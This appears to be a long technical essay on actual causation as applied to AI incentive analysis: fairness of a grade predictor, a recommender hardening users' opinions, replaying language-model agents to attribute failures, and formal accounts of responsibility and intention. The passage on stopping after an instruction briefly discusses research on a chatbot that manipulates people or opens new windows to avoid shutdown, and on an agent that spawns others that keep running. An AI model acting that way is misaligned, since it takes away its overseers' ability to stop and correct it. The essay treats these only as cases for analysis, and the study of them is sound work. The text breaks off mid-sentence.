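Everitt and colleagues note that their result on value of information doesn't need a causal diagram. In a diagram with only the box, savings and qualifying, an analyst could reverse the arrow from savings to the box. The diagram would fit the same probabilities and the value of information would be the same, but the box would now look like a cause of qualifying. Everitt and colleagues show that response incentives, like control incentives, do need the arrows to point in the right causal direction, because reversing one can hide the incentive without changing the probabilities.

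A variable can also have value of information when the agent doesn't observe it. The recommender that observes nothing would get 0.05 more clicks per user if it knew the kind of user. But the kind of user caused none of its posts, because the recommender couldn't find it out. If an agent already observes a variable and would do worse without it, then every optimal policy uses that variable in at least one context, but the variable may or may not have affected the decision in the particular context being examined.

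### Two meanings of "active path"

Some of the confusion arises because "active path" has two meanings. In their proofs, Everitt and colleagues call a path "active" if it is unblocked, so that d-separation allows dependence along it. *Actual Causation by Probabilistic Active Paths* (2022) extends the theories of Hitchcock and of Halpern and Pearl to probabilistic cases, and calls those theories "active path analyses of actual causation". In that paper, the phrase means something close to Hitchcock's active route, which has to follow the arrows.

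An unblocked path can run against the arrows, and whether it is unblocked depends on the graph and on which variables we know. A route is active or inactive because of the equations and what happened. Two variables can have an unblocked path between them without an active route, or an active route without an unblocked path. For example, the path from Dora's box back to her savings and forward to her qualifying is unblocked, but there is no active route from the box to qualifying because no directed path leads from one to the other.

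The opposite case is more dangerous for an investigator. In Everitt and colleagues' grade predictor, race can affect the prediction only through the applicant's high school. Knowing the school blocks that path, but race may still have caused the prediction through it, if the applicant would have attended a different school and received a different prediction had their race been different. Someone who read that there was "no active path" from race to the prediction, given the school, could wrongly conclude that race had played no part.

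### Breaking a tie by gender

The grade predictor's diagram admits no response incentive on gender, although gender is one of the system's two inputs. Let us add some numbers. The system predicts either a pass or a fail, it scores a point for each correct prediction, and the university rejects everyone whom it expects to fail. There are three schools:

| School | Applicants who would pass | Best prediction |
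|---|---|---|
| Hill | 80% | Pass |
| Lake | 50% | Either |
| Mill | 30% | Fail |

For applicants from Lake, the system will be right half the time whatever it predicts. Suppose it predicts a pass for men from Lake and a fail for women from Lake. No policy that uses school and gender can score higher, so this policy is optimal.

Maya went to Lake. The system predicts that she will fail, and the university rejects her. If we change her gender and let everything else follow from the equations, she still attends Lake but the system predicts a pass. Her gender was therefore a but-for cause of her rejection under an optimal policy, even though gender has no response incentive in the model.

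The incentive analysis is correct that not every optimal policy responds to gender, because another optimal policy predicts a pass for everybody from Lake. But the analysis doesn't imply that the university is using that other policy. Control incentives are different, because the proof of their test covers every policy.

Exact ties are probably rare, but a near tie is enough in practice because trained systems are seldom exactly optimal. If 51% of Lake's applicants would pass, predicting that the women will fail lowers accuracy among the women from 51% to 49%, a drop that a developer could easily miss.

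Gender can also become the tie-breaker without anyone choosing it. The developers might train the system on the records of 20 men and 20 women from Lake, and it might learn to predict whichever result was more common in each group. If the true pass rate were 50% for both groups, then about one time in three (2 × 0.412² ≈ 0.34) most of the men would have passed and most of the women failed, or the reverse. The system would then treat men and women differently because of an accident in the data, with no loss of expected accuracy.

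We can rule out gender as a cause from the graph alone only if the full diagram, including the deleted links, has no directed path from gender to the prediction. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) prove the corresponding result for fairness in *Counterfactual Fairness*, showing that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute (such as race or gender) does not affect. Removing gender from the grade predictor's inputs would make it counterfactually fair with respect to gender. Removing high school instead would eliminate the response incentive on race, but gender would still be an input and could still break a tie.

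Someone with access to the deployed system can learn more than the graph shows. To test whether gender caused Maya's rejection, the university can change the entry for gender and run the prediction again, using the same random numbers if the system uses any. To test race, the university would also have to know which school she would have attended if her race had been different.

### Counterfactual fairness and the individual applicant

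Everitt and colleagues' theorem linking response incentives to counterfactual fairness is about all optimal policies, while Maya's complaint is about one prediction by one policy. She can conclude from the theorem only that the university could have had an equally accurate system that was fair with respect to gender. That may be useful to point out in a complaint, but it isn't evidence about why the system rejected her.

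Finding a response incentive on race doesn't settle an individual complaint either. Every optimal policy predicts a pass for applicants from Hill and a fail for those from Mill, so race has a response incentive as long as it determines which of the two schools at least one applicant attends. Omar lived next door to Mill and would have gone there whatever his race. The system predicted that he would fail, as any optimal system would have, but his race did not cause that prediction.

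It might seem that counterfactual fairness itself, unlike the theorem about incentives, is exactly what Maya and Omar need. Kusner and colleagues relate it closely to actual causation, saying that a protected attribute should not be a cause of the prediction "in any individual instance". *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) likewise puts the requirement in terms of one person, for whom the prediction should not have been different if her protected attribute had been. But the formal condition compares probabilities. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, it is

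$$P(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathrm{pa}^D, a) = P(D = d \mid \mathrm{pa}^D, a)$$

where *D* is the decision, *a* the person's actual attribute, *a*′ an alternative, and $\mathrm{pa}^D$ what the system observed. The equation must hold for every possible decision *d*.

A policy can be counterfactually fair and still let gender decide every case at Lake. Suppose the system flips a coin for each applicant from Lake. On heads it predicts a pass for men and a fail for women, and on tails the reverse. The policy is counterfactually fair because each applicant has a 50% chance of a predicted pass and would have the same chance with a different gender. But given how the coin landed, a different gender would have reversed each applicant's prediction. If Maya's coin came up heads, for example, the system predicted that she would fail, and it would have predicted a pass if she were a man. Everitt and colleagues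 have to account for such policies in their proof, and they do so by replacing the coin with a rule that always picks the same one of the available predictions.

The condition does not detect the coin's role because it does not take the actual decision as given. Kusner and colleagues contrast their definition with an example by Pearl and colleagues, who take the decision as given and ask how likely it is that a different attribute would have changed it. This question is more relevant to someone the system has already rejected. In Maya's case, that probability is 100%.

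Even without randomness, race can also be an actual cause of a counterfactually fair decision. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer can't observe aggressive driving, which causes accidents and also makes people more likely to choose red cars. Drivers of one race also prefer red cars but have no more accidents than others, so pricing by colour alone would penalise them. If the relationships are linear, a standard regression on both colour and race corrects for this and makes the price counterfactually fair.

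Suppose a car's redness is 1 point for aggressive driving plus 1 point for belonging to the group, and the insurer charges for each point of redness but gives members a 1-point discount. A calm member has a redness of 1 and pays nothing extra. If she had not been a member, her redness would have been 0 and she would still have paid nothing extra, so her race was not a cause of her price under the but-for test. But the modified Halpern–Pearl definition allows us to hold her car's redness at 1. If she had not been a member and her car's redness had stayed at 1, she would have had no discount and would have paid for 1 point, so her race was a cause of her price under that definition. The but-for test seems closer to what should decide a discrimination complaint here, because the discount only cancels an effect that her race had on the colour of her car.

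Even an undisputed finding of causation may not show that a decision was unfair. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) gives the example of a driver with a severe visual impairment, which is a protected attribute because it is a disability. The impairment affects how well the person can drive, and it seems fair for an insurer to consider that ability. Kusner and colleagues mention variants of their definition that allow an attribute to affect a decision along some paths but not others, and Beckers uses actual causation to refine that idea. No causal test can determine which paths are acceptable, so somebody still has to decide.

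### Stopping after an instruction

Designers generally want an agent to have a response incentive on its shutdown button. Suppose an agent works through a backlog of invoices and stops when an operator tells it to or when no invoices are left. Its objective rewards stopping in both cases, so every optimal policy responds to the instruction whenever invoices remain. One afternoon, an operator sends the instruction just after the agent has filed the last invoice, and the agent stops. The operator reports that the shutdown procedure worked, but the agent would have stopped at that moment anyway.

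The instruction was not a but-for cause of the stop. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the instruction and the empty backlog were jointly a cause if they took effect at the same time. If the program instead found the backlog empty and exited before reading the instruction, this is late preemption, and the instruction was not part of a cause.

Formal definitions of obedience don't separate these cases, because they were built for a different purpose. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study a chatbot that earns reward for keeping a person talking, and that might manipulate the person or open a new chat window to avoid shutdown. Writing *H* = 0 for a request to shut down and *S* = 0 for shutdown, they call an agent obedient if

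$$P(S = 0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)) = 1$$

An obedient agent is certain to shut down if we intervene to make the request. The paper also defines a weaker version, "obedient on distribution", which requires only that the agent never keeps running after a person actually makes the request.

Neither condition covers what happens without a request. An agent that always shuts down satisfies both, even though instructions never affect what it does. So does the invoice agent, whether or not it has work left. Omitting this case is reasonable in a safety requirement, where the main concern is that the agent stops. But it means an operator can't determine from a perfect record of obedience what made the agent stop on a particular occasion.

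A response incentive requires the instruction to change what the agent does in at least some cases, but the agent need not obey it. Carey and Everitt consider a policy that manipulates the person and then does the opposite of what she asks, so it responds to every instruction without obeying any. An analyst who finds a response incentive on a shutdown button should therefore check how the agent responds before calling it an incentive to obey.

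Carey and Everitt also separate the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself. Their model can therefore represent an agent that decides to stop but can't, for example because it has created other agents that keep running. It can also represent a person pulling the plug, in which case the request stops the agent whatever the agent decides. So a log entry that reads "instruction sent, agent stopped" could describe an agent that obeyed, lost power, or had finished its work.

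A test of the stop instruction has the same problem if the agent is sometimes idle. Suppose the operators send the instruction 100 times and the agent stops every time, but the backlog was already empty in 30 of those trials. The instruction made a difference in at most 70 trials. To test whether it works, the operators should send it while there are invoices left, and run comparable trials in which they send nothing. To find out what happened on the afternoon in question, they need to know how many invoices remained when the instruction arrived.

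## Modelling the actual run and estimating what caused its outcome

An incentive diagram of the invoice agent might have a node for the backlog, but it would not record how many invoices were left when the operator told the agent to stop. To investigate an incident, someone has to turn the diagram into a model of that particular run. They have to choose variables for what happened, estimate the unobserved background factors, and look for evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

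### From policies to single actions

A decision node in an incentive diagram often represents the choice of a whole policy, but a complaint about a recommender is usually about one post. To examine the complaint, the investigator has to add a node for each post that might matter and another for the user's opinion after that post.

Giving each node a date also removes loops. A user's clicks affect which posts she sees next, and those posts affect her later clicks, but Tuesday's post can't affect Monday's click. Halpern and Pearl point out that a modeller can always time-stamp events to get a model without loops.

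A policy can be a but-for cause of an outcome when no single action is. Suppose the recommender shows Ana ten political posts in a week, any one of which would have been enough to harden her opinion. Her opinion would not have hardened under a policy of showing only ordinary posts, but it still would have if only one of the ten had been replaced with an ordinary post. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the ten posts are jointly a cause. If the model also records which post hardened her opinion, the first one is a cause by itself, like Suzy's rock.

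The post can also be a but-for cause of the outcome when the choice of policy is not. Suppose the platform was choosing between two policies. One puts political posts in the feed, and the other puts ordinary posts there and sends everyone a political email in the evening. Either would have hardened Eli's opinion, so choosing the first made no difference to whether it hardened. But the first policy sends no email, so if the feed had shown him an ordinary post under that policy, his opinion would not have hardened.

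An investigator who copies the decision node from an incentive diagram may answer a question about the policy when the complaint was about the post.

### A node for the screen

Even when the model is about one post, adding a variable can change what counts as a cause. Suppose Fay, a persuadable user, sees a political post, her opinion hardens, and she clicks. She is also one of the 10% of users who would have clicked on an ordinary post. Did the political post cause her click?

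Let *D* = 1 if the post is political, *O* = 1 if her opinion is hardened and *U* = 1 if she clicks. For Fay, *O* = *D* and *U* = ¬*D* ∨ *O*. If we change *D* to 0, she still clicks, and she still clicks if we hold *O* at 1. So under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the post did not cause the click. (These are the equations of "Boulder", with the post as the boulder and the change of opinion as the ducking.)

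We can now add a variable *S* for what the screen showed when Fay decided whether to click. By then she had read the post, and it had changed her opinion. The click depends on the screen and her opinion, so *U* = ¬*S* ∨ *O*. The definition now lets us hold *S* at 1 while we change *D* to 0. Fay then reads an ordinary post first, keeps her old opinion, and finds a political post on her screen. She doesn't click, so the original post now counts as a cause of the click.

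The new variable's position matters. If her opinion also depends on *S*, holding the screen fixed also holds her opinion fixed, and she clicks whatever the recommender chose.

| Model | Equations | Did the post cause the click? |
|---|---|---|
| No screen variable | *O* = *D*, *U* = ¬*D* ∨ *O* | No |
| Screen affects only the click | *S* = *D*, *O* = *D*, *U* = ¬*S* ∨ *O* | Yes |
| Screen affects opinion and click | *S* = *D*, *O* = *S*, *U* = ¬*S* ∨ *O* | No |

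The model in the middle row makes the same comparison for Fay that the control incentive makes for the average user. Both comparisons test whether there would be a click if the post were political but the user's opinion were what it would have been after an ordinary post. Without *S*, the modified definition can't make this comparison, because changing the post also changes its direct influence on the click. An investigator who has just read an incentive analysis might add *S* without noticing that doing so determines the conclusion about what caused the click.

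### Which model to use

Halpern and Pearl do not see cases like Fay's as a problem, because they hold that a claim about actual causation is always relative to a model. They think people who disagree about a cause should argue about which model represents the situation better. That seems sensible, but the investigator still needs grounds for preferring one model.

McDonald collects the conditions that philosophers have proposed for choosing a causal model. Nearly everyone agrees that a model should imply only true things about the situation. The values of one variable should exclude each other and cover all the possibilities, and the values of different variables should be able to occur together. She argues that whether a model meets these conditions depends on what we allow to vary. Suppose a switch determines which of two tracks a train takes. If only one train is possible, separate variables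 for the two tracks break the last condition, because the train can't be on both. If there could have been a second train, the variables satisfy it, and flipping the switch counts as a cause of the train's arrival.

The same question arises for Fay. *D* and *S* can differ only if her app sometimes shows an old post from its memory. If it always shows whatever the recommender has just chosen, the model shouldn't allow one to be held fixed while the other changes. The engineers should be able to find out how the app behaves, but they would still have to decide whether a rare fault is worth taking seriously.

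Other proposals concern which variables a modeller may leave out. McDonald reports J. Dmitri Gallow's view that it is harmless to omit a variable that "fully mediates" between two others, meaning that it lies between them and no direct arrow joins them. The screen fully mediates between the post and the click, so we may omit it on this view, but doing so changes the answer under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. This does not really contradict Gallow, who has his own theory of causation, but it is a reason not to combine one author's rule for models with another's test for causation.

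McDonald adds that a model must include any variable that lies between two others when a direct arrow also joins those two. Fay's opinion is such a variable in the model without the screen. McDonald's rule therefore excludes a model with only posts and clicks, which are roughly all that a platform's log contains.

Some philosophers also want a model's verdicts to be stable, so that adding or removing a variable doesn't reverse them. According to McDonald, few of them think stability is enough, and Halpern argues that stability follows from taking normality into account. In Fay's case, normality makes the verdict stable if a screen that shows what the recommender chose is more normal than one that doesn't. The normality ranking then excludes the situation that made the post a cause, so the post is not a cause in any of the three models.

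The outcome variable has to be chosen as carefully as the others, as the file server example showed. In the recommender's diagram, *U* records only whether Fay clicked, because the recommender earns its reward from clicks. If *U* recorded which post she clicked, the political post would be a but-for cause, because without it she would have clicked a different one.

Lee and Bareinboim argue that the question determines how much detail to include. This is their reply to the possible objection that anything affecting the details of an outcome becomes a cause once the model is detailed enough. Someone who asks why the bottle shattered wants to know why it shattered rather than staying whole, not what caused the exact pattern of the pieces. So the investigator should take the outcome from the complaint, not from the utility node. For example, "Why did the platform get a click from Fay?" and "Why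 did Fay click on that political post?" have different answers.

### The probability of necessity

With the variables and equations settled, the investigator may still not know the context. A user who saw a political post and ended up with a hardened opinion may be like Ana or like Ben. If nobody can tell which, it is still possible to estimate how likely it is that the post made the difference. This is the probability of necessity, the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the action, given that both occurred:

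$$\mathrm{PN} = P(Y_{x'} \neq y \mid X = x,\ Y = y)$$

Here *x* is the action and *y* the outcome that occurred, and *x*′ is the alternative to the action.

Halpern and Pearl describe this as related to actual causation but different from it. It is the probability that the but-for test is satisfied. For Carla, it is zero because she would have got the email if she had missed the post, although the feed was an actual cause under their definitions. An investigator who prefers another test can add up the probabilities of the contexts in which that test is satisfied.

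In the original population, the probability of necessity was 0.6, but we could calculate it only because we made up the shares of each kind of user. A platform that assigns posts at random learns only that 50% of users are hardened after a political post and 20% after an ordinary one.

These rates still limit the probability of necessity to between 0.6 and 1. Let *b* be the share of users who harden either way. They are among the 20% who harden after an ordinary post, so *b* lies between 0 and 0.2. The users who harden only after a political post are the remaining 0.5 − *b*, so the probability of necessity is (0.5 − *b*) / 0.5. This is 0.6 if *b* is 0.2, and 1 if *b* is 0.

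Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived the general bounds in 2000. If $p_1$ is the rate of the outcome with the action and $p_0$ the rate without it, and nothing affects both the choice of action and the outcome,

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}\right) \;\le\; \mathrm{PN} \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{1 - p_0}{p_1}\right)$$

In the recommender, the lower bound is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The upper bound is 1, because 0.8 / 0.5 is more than 1. These bounds require no assumption about the kinds of user, so if a platform says "the post probably changed nothing" about a hardened user, its own experiment contradicts that claim. In general, the lower bound is above one half whenever the action more than doubles the rate of the outcome.

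### Two populations with the same incentive

Both ends of the range are possible. The table compares the original population with one in which nobody hardens regardless of the post.

| | Original population | Other population |
|---|---|---|
| Harden only after a political post | 30% | 50% |
| Harden only after an ordinary post | None | 20% |
| Harden either way | 20% | None |
| Never harden | 50% | 30% |
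| Hardened after a political post | 50% | 50% |
| Hardened after an ordinary post | 20% | 20% |
| Clicks per user on political posts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, with opinions as an ordinary post would have left them | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.6 | 1 |

Ordinary posts get 0.1 clicks per user in both populations. The two models have the same graph, the same optimal policy and the same incentive to influence opinion, and no experiment on posts, opinions and clicks could distinguish them.

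Carey illustrates the gap between experiments and counterfactuals with two models of a sprinkler and a lawn. In the first, 90% of lawns are healthy only with sprinkling and 10% only without it. In the second, some lawns are always healthy, some are healthy only with sprinkling, and some are never healthy. Carey gives these groups shares of 5%, 90% and 5%, but matching the first model's experimental results requires 10%, 80% and 10%. With the corrected shares, if a lawn was sprinkled and is healthy, the sprinkling was certainly necessary for its health in the first model, and was necessary with a probability of 8/9 in the second. Tian and Pearl's bounds on this probability are 8/9 and 1.

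An investigator can narrow the range with an assumption or with more data. If political posts never prevent anyone from hardening, the second population is impossible and the answer is exactly 0.6. This assumption, called monotonicity, is often plausible for a drug or a poison but less so for political posts, since some people react against what they read.

Records of what users chose for themselves can also raise the lower bound. Suppose the platform runs the same experiment but normally lets people pick their own posts. Half pick political posts, and 80% of them harden, which is 40% of all users. The other half pick ordinary posts, and 30% of them harden, which is 15% of all users. The experiment shows that 20% of all users would harden after an ordinary post. Subtracting the 15% who picked an ordinary post and hardened leaves at most 5% who picked a political post but would have hardened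 anyway. The post therefore made the difference for at least 35 in every 40 users who picked a political post and hardened, which raises the lower bound from 0.6 to 0.875.

Knowing more about the person also helps. If only 2% of users with Ana's reading history harden after an ordinary post and 50% do after a political one, the range for someone like her is 0.96 to 1. But the experiment must have included enough people with that history to measure those rates.

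Showing one user both kinds of post in turn can establish what caused the outcome only if the first post has no lasting effect on her and she is still the same kind of user when she sees the second. A post that hardens opinions presumably does have a lasting effect.

### Sober's Connecting Principle

Elliott Sober's Connecting Principle, proposed in the 1980s, links general causation to particular causation. If an event of type C and an event of type E have both occurred, then the more strongly C promotes E in the population, the more support there is for the claim that the first event caused the second.

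Political posts raise the rate of hardening by 30 percentage points in both populations in the table. If that difference measures how strongly the posts promote hardening, the principle equally supports the claim about a particular post in both populations, even though the probability of necessity is 0.6 in one and 1 in the other.

Sober can reply that, on his account, a general cause must not lower the probability of its effect under any background conditions. In the second population, political posts stop 20% of users from hardening, so the posts are not a general cause of hardening there. In a population without such users, the probability of necessity equals its lower bound, which rises with the strength of the posts' effect.

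The probability of necessity also depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose that in a third population, political posts raise the rate of hardening from 60% to 90% and never prevent it. The difference is again 30 points, but the probability of necessity is only 0.3 / 0.9, or one in three. Sober's principle concerns evidential support, which he need not treat as a probability. An investigator who wants a probability should divide the difference by the rate of the outcome after the action.

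The size of an incentive is an even worse guide to what caused the outcome. If each click earned the recommender ten points instead of one, the gap in expected utility that reveals its control incentive would grow from 0.3 to 3, but the posts would affect users exactly as before.

### Rerunning an agent from its log

An investigator can't return Ana to the moment before she saw the post, but can sometimes come close to this with a software agent by restoring the agent and its surroundings to their state before some step, changing that step and letting the agent continue. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of research on language-model agents, describes several such methods. It defines the effect of an event as the utility of the actual run minus the utility of a rerun without that event.

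To test what would have happened without a step, one can delete it, replace it with a better one or have the agent choose again. CausalFlow, one of the methods in the survey, replaces the step with a feasible alternative and checks whether the run then succeeds. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead resamples the step from the agent's own policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, resampling shows no shift, even though a correct step might have saved the run. Replacing the step is then the better test of whether the mistake mattered.

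Language models usually sample each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution, so two runs from the same state can differ. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) cites such divergence as a reason not to rely on full reruns, since later steps may change for reasons unrelated to what was edited. Its system instead edits the agent's context at a single decision point.

Another remedy is to rerun the original step as well. Suppose an agent failed after sending an email. The investigator restores the state just before the email and runs it forward 100 times with the same email and 100 times with a corrected one. The agent fails 80 times with the original and 20 times with the correction. A single successful rerun with the corrected email would be weak evidence, because one run in five succeeds even with the original. With both failure rates, the same bounds as before place the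 probability of necessity between (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75 and 1.

### Keeping the sampling noise

To get a single answer instead of a range, we have to keep the random factors the same as in the actual run, as we do in any counterfactual, including the noise the program used to pick each token. But different ways of using this noise to pick tokens can produce the same token probabilities but different counterfactuals.

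Suppose an agent was choosing between three words, "send", "ask" and "wait". With the original email in its context, their probabilities were 40%, 30% and 30%, and the agent wrote "ask". With a corrected email, the probabilities would have been 10%, 30% and 60%. Would the agent still have written "ask" if it had been given the corrected email?

A program can pick a word by giving each word a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, then drawing a number from that interval. If the program lists the words in the order above, "ask" originally had the stretch from 0.4 to 0.7. After the correction, that whole stretch belongs to "wait", so the agent would certainly have written "wait". If the program lists "ask" first, its stretch runs from 0 to 0.3 both before and after the correction, so the agent would certainly have written "ask".

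In 2019, Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed the Gumbel-max model, whose answer does not depend on the order of the list. It draws a separate random number for each word from a Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the word's probability, and picks the word with the highest total. To find the counterfactual, we keep the random numbers and change the probabilities. In the example, there is a 10/13 probability (about 77%) that the agent would still have written "ask". Otherwise it would have written "wait". It would never have switched to "send", because the correction made "send" less likely relative to "ask".

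In 2024, Ivi Chatzi and colleagues applied this idea to language models and called it counterfactual token generation. After an edit, the model regenerates the rest of the text with the same noise it used the first time.

All three procedures produce any given word with the same frequency, so no amount of output can show which one a system uses. An engineer with access to the code can check. For anyone else, the Gumbel-max model is an assumption, and with only two possible outcomes it amounts to assuming monotonicity. Applied to whether a user hardens, it would give 0.6 for the recommender, the bottom of the range, but this isn't evidence that the true value is 0.6.

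Keeping the original run's noise also becomes less meaningful as a rerun goes on. If the corrected email leads the agent to write one extra word early in its reply, the random number that originally picked the tenth word may now pick a word in a different part of the sentence.

### Does the rerun match the original?

A replay can also go wrong because something in the surroundings has changed, such as a web page or a process that the snapshot missed. Pakhomov (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested restored snapshots at 24 points in agents' runs. The snapshots had identical digital fingerprints, and the processes that ran them started from the same random seed. The restored copies agreed with each other at all 24 points, but they differed from the live agent's later behaviour at 9 points in one comparison and 20 in another.

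This result is a concern for anyone who checks a replay only by running it twice, because the two copies might match each other exactly and still differ from the incident. The investigator should first replay the run with nothing changed and compare it with the log.

Pakhomov argues that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on its history should either carry out such an intervention or use an estimate checked against interventions. He lists several methods that already rerun agents from a saved point, but none of them includes a report of how faithful its replays are. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats the question of which reconstructed states are good enough to analyse as separate from finding the cause.

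### Benchmarks of failure attribution

Most explanations of why agents fail come from a person reading the log. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this for teams of agents. Its dataset, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. An algorithm built all but one of the systems to answer questions from two existing benchmarks. The exception is Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by people.

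Three experts labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. They spent about 84 hours in total, were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, and discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed. Language models then predicted these labels by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it and choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake.

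The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. On the logs of the hand-designed team, the best step accuracy was only 8.77%. These figures are from models of 2025 or earlier, including OpenAI's o1, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. However, *ReplayRCA* (2026) still describes reported step accuracies as low.

The labels are also a questionable standard for causation. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, and they label the earliest such mistake. Unlike the but-for test, their definition also adjusts all the later steps "to ensure correctness".

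Suppose one agent looks up the wrong figure at step 3, another makes an unrelated arithmetic mistake at step 9, and either mistake is enough to make the answer wrong. If we correct only step 3 and let the team continue, the team still fails. Under the definition in Who&When, however, correcting step 3 also corrects step 9, so step 3 is decisive. Step 9 is not decisive, because correcting it leaves the wrong figure from step 3 in place. If the two mistakes had come in the opposite order, the arithmetic mistake would have been decisive instead. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the two mistakes would jointly be a cause in either order.

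The experts did not rerun anything either, so a model that scores well on Who&When agrees with their untested judgement of what a correction would have done. Some newer systems imitate that judgement. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents EMFA, which has a model assess whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure. If several repairs seem sufficient, EMFA uses fixed rules about responsibility to choose between them. The rules may be reasonable, but the result then reflects a policy on blame as well as a finding about causes.

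According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Who&When Pro, a successor to the dataset, is instead built by replaying the beginning of a successful run and then inserting an error, so its builders know where the failure began. The inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own, though.

*ReplayRCA* does not use the label. It scores a diagnosis by rerunning the agent with the suggested step changed and comparing the results with placebo reruns that keep the original action. This is much closer to a test of causation, but *ReplayRCA* notes that an effective change need not be at the earliest cause of the failure. A diagnosis that names step 9, where an agent could have noticed a colleague's mistake, gets the same credit as one that names step 3, where the colleague could have avoided it.

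All these benchmarks are about why a team failed at its task. In an incident, the agent may have done its task well and harmed somebody along the way, as the recommender did when it got a click from Ana. The investigator then needs a check for the harm, which a benchmark's measure of success won't provide. When the harm is to a person, as with Ana, a replay can at most show which post the recommender would have chosen instead. The investigator still needs a model of Ana to estimate how she would have reacted to that post.

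## From cause to responsibility: intention, knowledge and foreseeability

Showing that a political post caused Ana's opinion to harden doesn't show that anybody is responsible for the change. In *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) give the example of a driver who loses consciousness at the wheel and causes a crash but is not responsible for it.

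People often confuse causation with responsibility. Kacianka and colleagues describe experiments about two gardeners who were told which fertiliser to use. One used the wrong fertiliser, and the plants died. When researchers asked about the causal effect of the fertiliser, most participants named the gardener who had broken the rule. They named him more often if he had done it on purpose and less often if it was an accident. So a witness who says that a recommender "caused" something may mean that it was at fault.

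### Adding beliefs to causes

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) sets three conditions for an agent to be responsible for an outcome. The agent must have had control over its action, the action must have caused the outcome, and the agent must have believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. For an AI system, he takes control to mean only that the action came from its program running correctly. That leaves the causal condition and the epistemic one, which concerns the agent's beliefs.

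Beckers uses his own CNESS definition for the causal condition instead of the modified Halpern–Pearl one. One of his reasons is a new version of the case in which *A* loads *B*'s gun, *B* doesn't shoot, and *C* kills the prisoner. In the new version, *C* shoots only because *B* doesn't. Under the modified definition, *A*'s loading and *B*'s holding back are now jointly a cause of the death, because the prisoner would have lived if *B* had fired an empty gun. Beckers thinks it is a mistake to hold *A* responsible on these grounds. Under CNESS, loading a gun that nobody fires is not a cause of the death.

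The epistemic condition is met if the agent had an alternative *a*′ to its action *a* for which, by its own probabilities, one of these holds:

1. The outcome was less likely under *a*′ than under *a*.
2. The outcome was equally likely under both, but *a*′ was less likely to *cause* it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as ingredients of responsibility, but don't define responsibility itself. They measure blameworthiness by how much likelier the agent made the outcome, allowing for how burdensome the alternative would have been. For comparison, Beckers builds a definition of responsibility from their work that combines the modified Halpern–Pearl definition of causation with clause 1 alone.

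On an earlier account by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, responsibility instead depends on whether the agent could have made it less likely that its action would cause the outcome. Beckers gives a counterexample in which an assassin can leave a switch off, in which case he thinks a bomb has a 60% chance of exploding, or turn it on and make the explosion certain. Because of how the detonators are wired, turning it on lowers the chance that his choice will cause the explosion from 60% to 40%. He turns it on, and the bomb explodes because of it. He is surely responsible, so the probability of the outcome has to take priority over the probability of causing it.

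Clause 2 covers cases like Carla's. Suppose that in the recommender's model of the world, the backup email is certain to work. A political post in the feed then doesn't make Carla's opinion more likely to harden, so clause 1 is not met and the recommender is not responsible under the definition built from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. The recommender is responsible under Beckers's own definition, because the political post causes the hardening and an ordinary post would not have caused it.

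That result depends on having no variable between the feed and Carla's opinion. If we add one for whether she read the post in her feed, the case has the structure of the railway switch. CNESS then counts either choice as a cause (the ordinary post works by triggering the email), so clause 2 fails as well.

Beckers treats responsibility in this sense as a question to settle before blame. Blame also depends on whether the outcome was bad and on what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it. He leaves intention to future work.

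### Definitions of intention

Several researchers have defined intention with the same kind of counterfactual. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so by this definition she intends them to grow.

Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave a formal definition of intention in 2015, using influence diagrams. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe it, an agent's intention is a smallest set of variables such that, if they were guaranteed the values that the agent's action gives them, some other action would be at least as good. Requiring a smallest set leaves out side effects.

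Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner moved this definition into structural causal models and restricted which other actions count. They justify the restriction with the example of Daniel, a philanthropist choosing between a programme that would support 5 schools and 4 clinics and one that would support 2 schools and 5 clinics. He values each school or clinic at 1 and the overhead of either programme at −1, so he picks the first programme, for a total of 8. If he were guaranteed the 5 schools, the second programme would be worth 9 and he would switch to it, so by the 2015 test he intended to support only schools. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he would need a guarantee of both the schools and the clinics before giving up the programme, so he intended to support both.

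This tells us which variables an agent intended to affect, but not which values it intended them to have. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the intended value is the best of those the agent considers possible. Ward and colleagues object that an agent could then intend an outcome it has no influence over, such as a user falling asleep with the app still playing. Their own definition works with outcomes in particular contexts. An agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome if, for some alternative policy $\hat\pi$,

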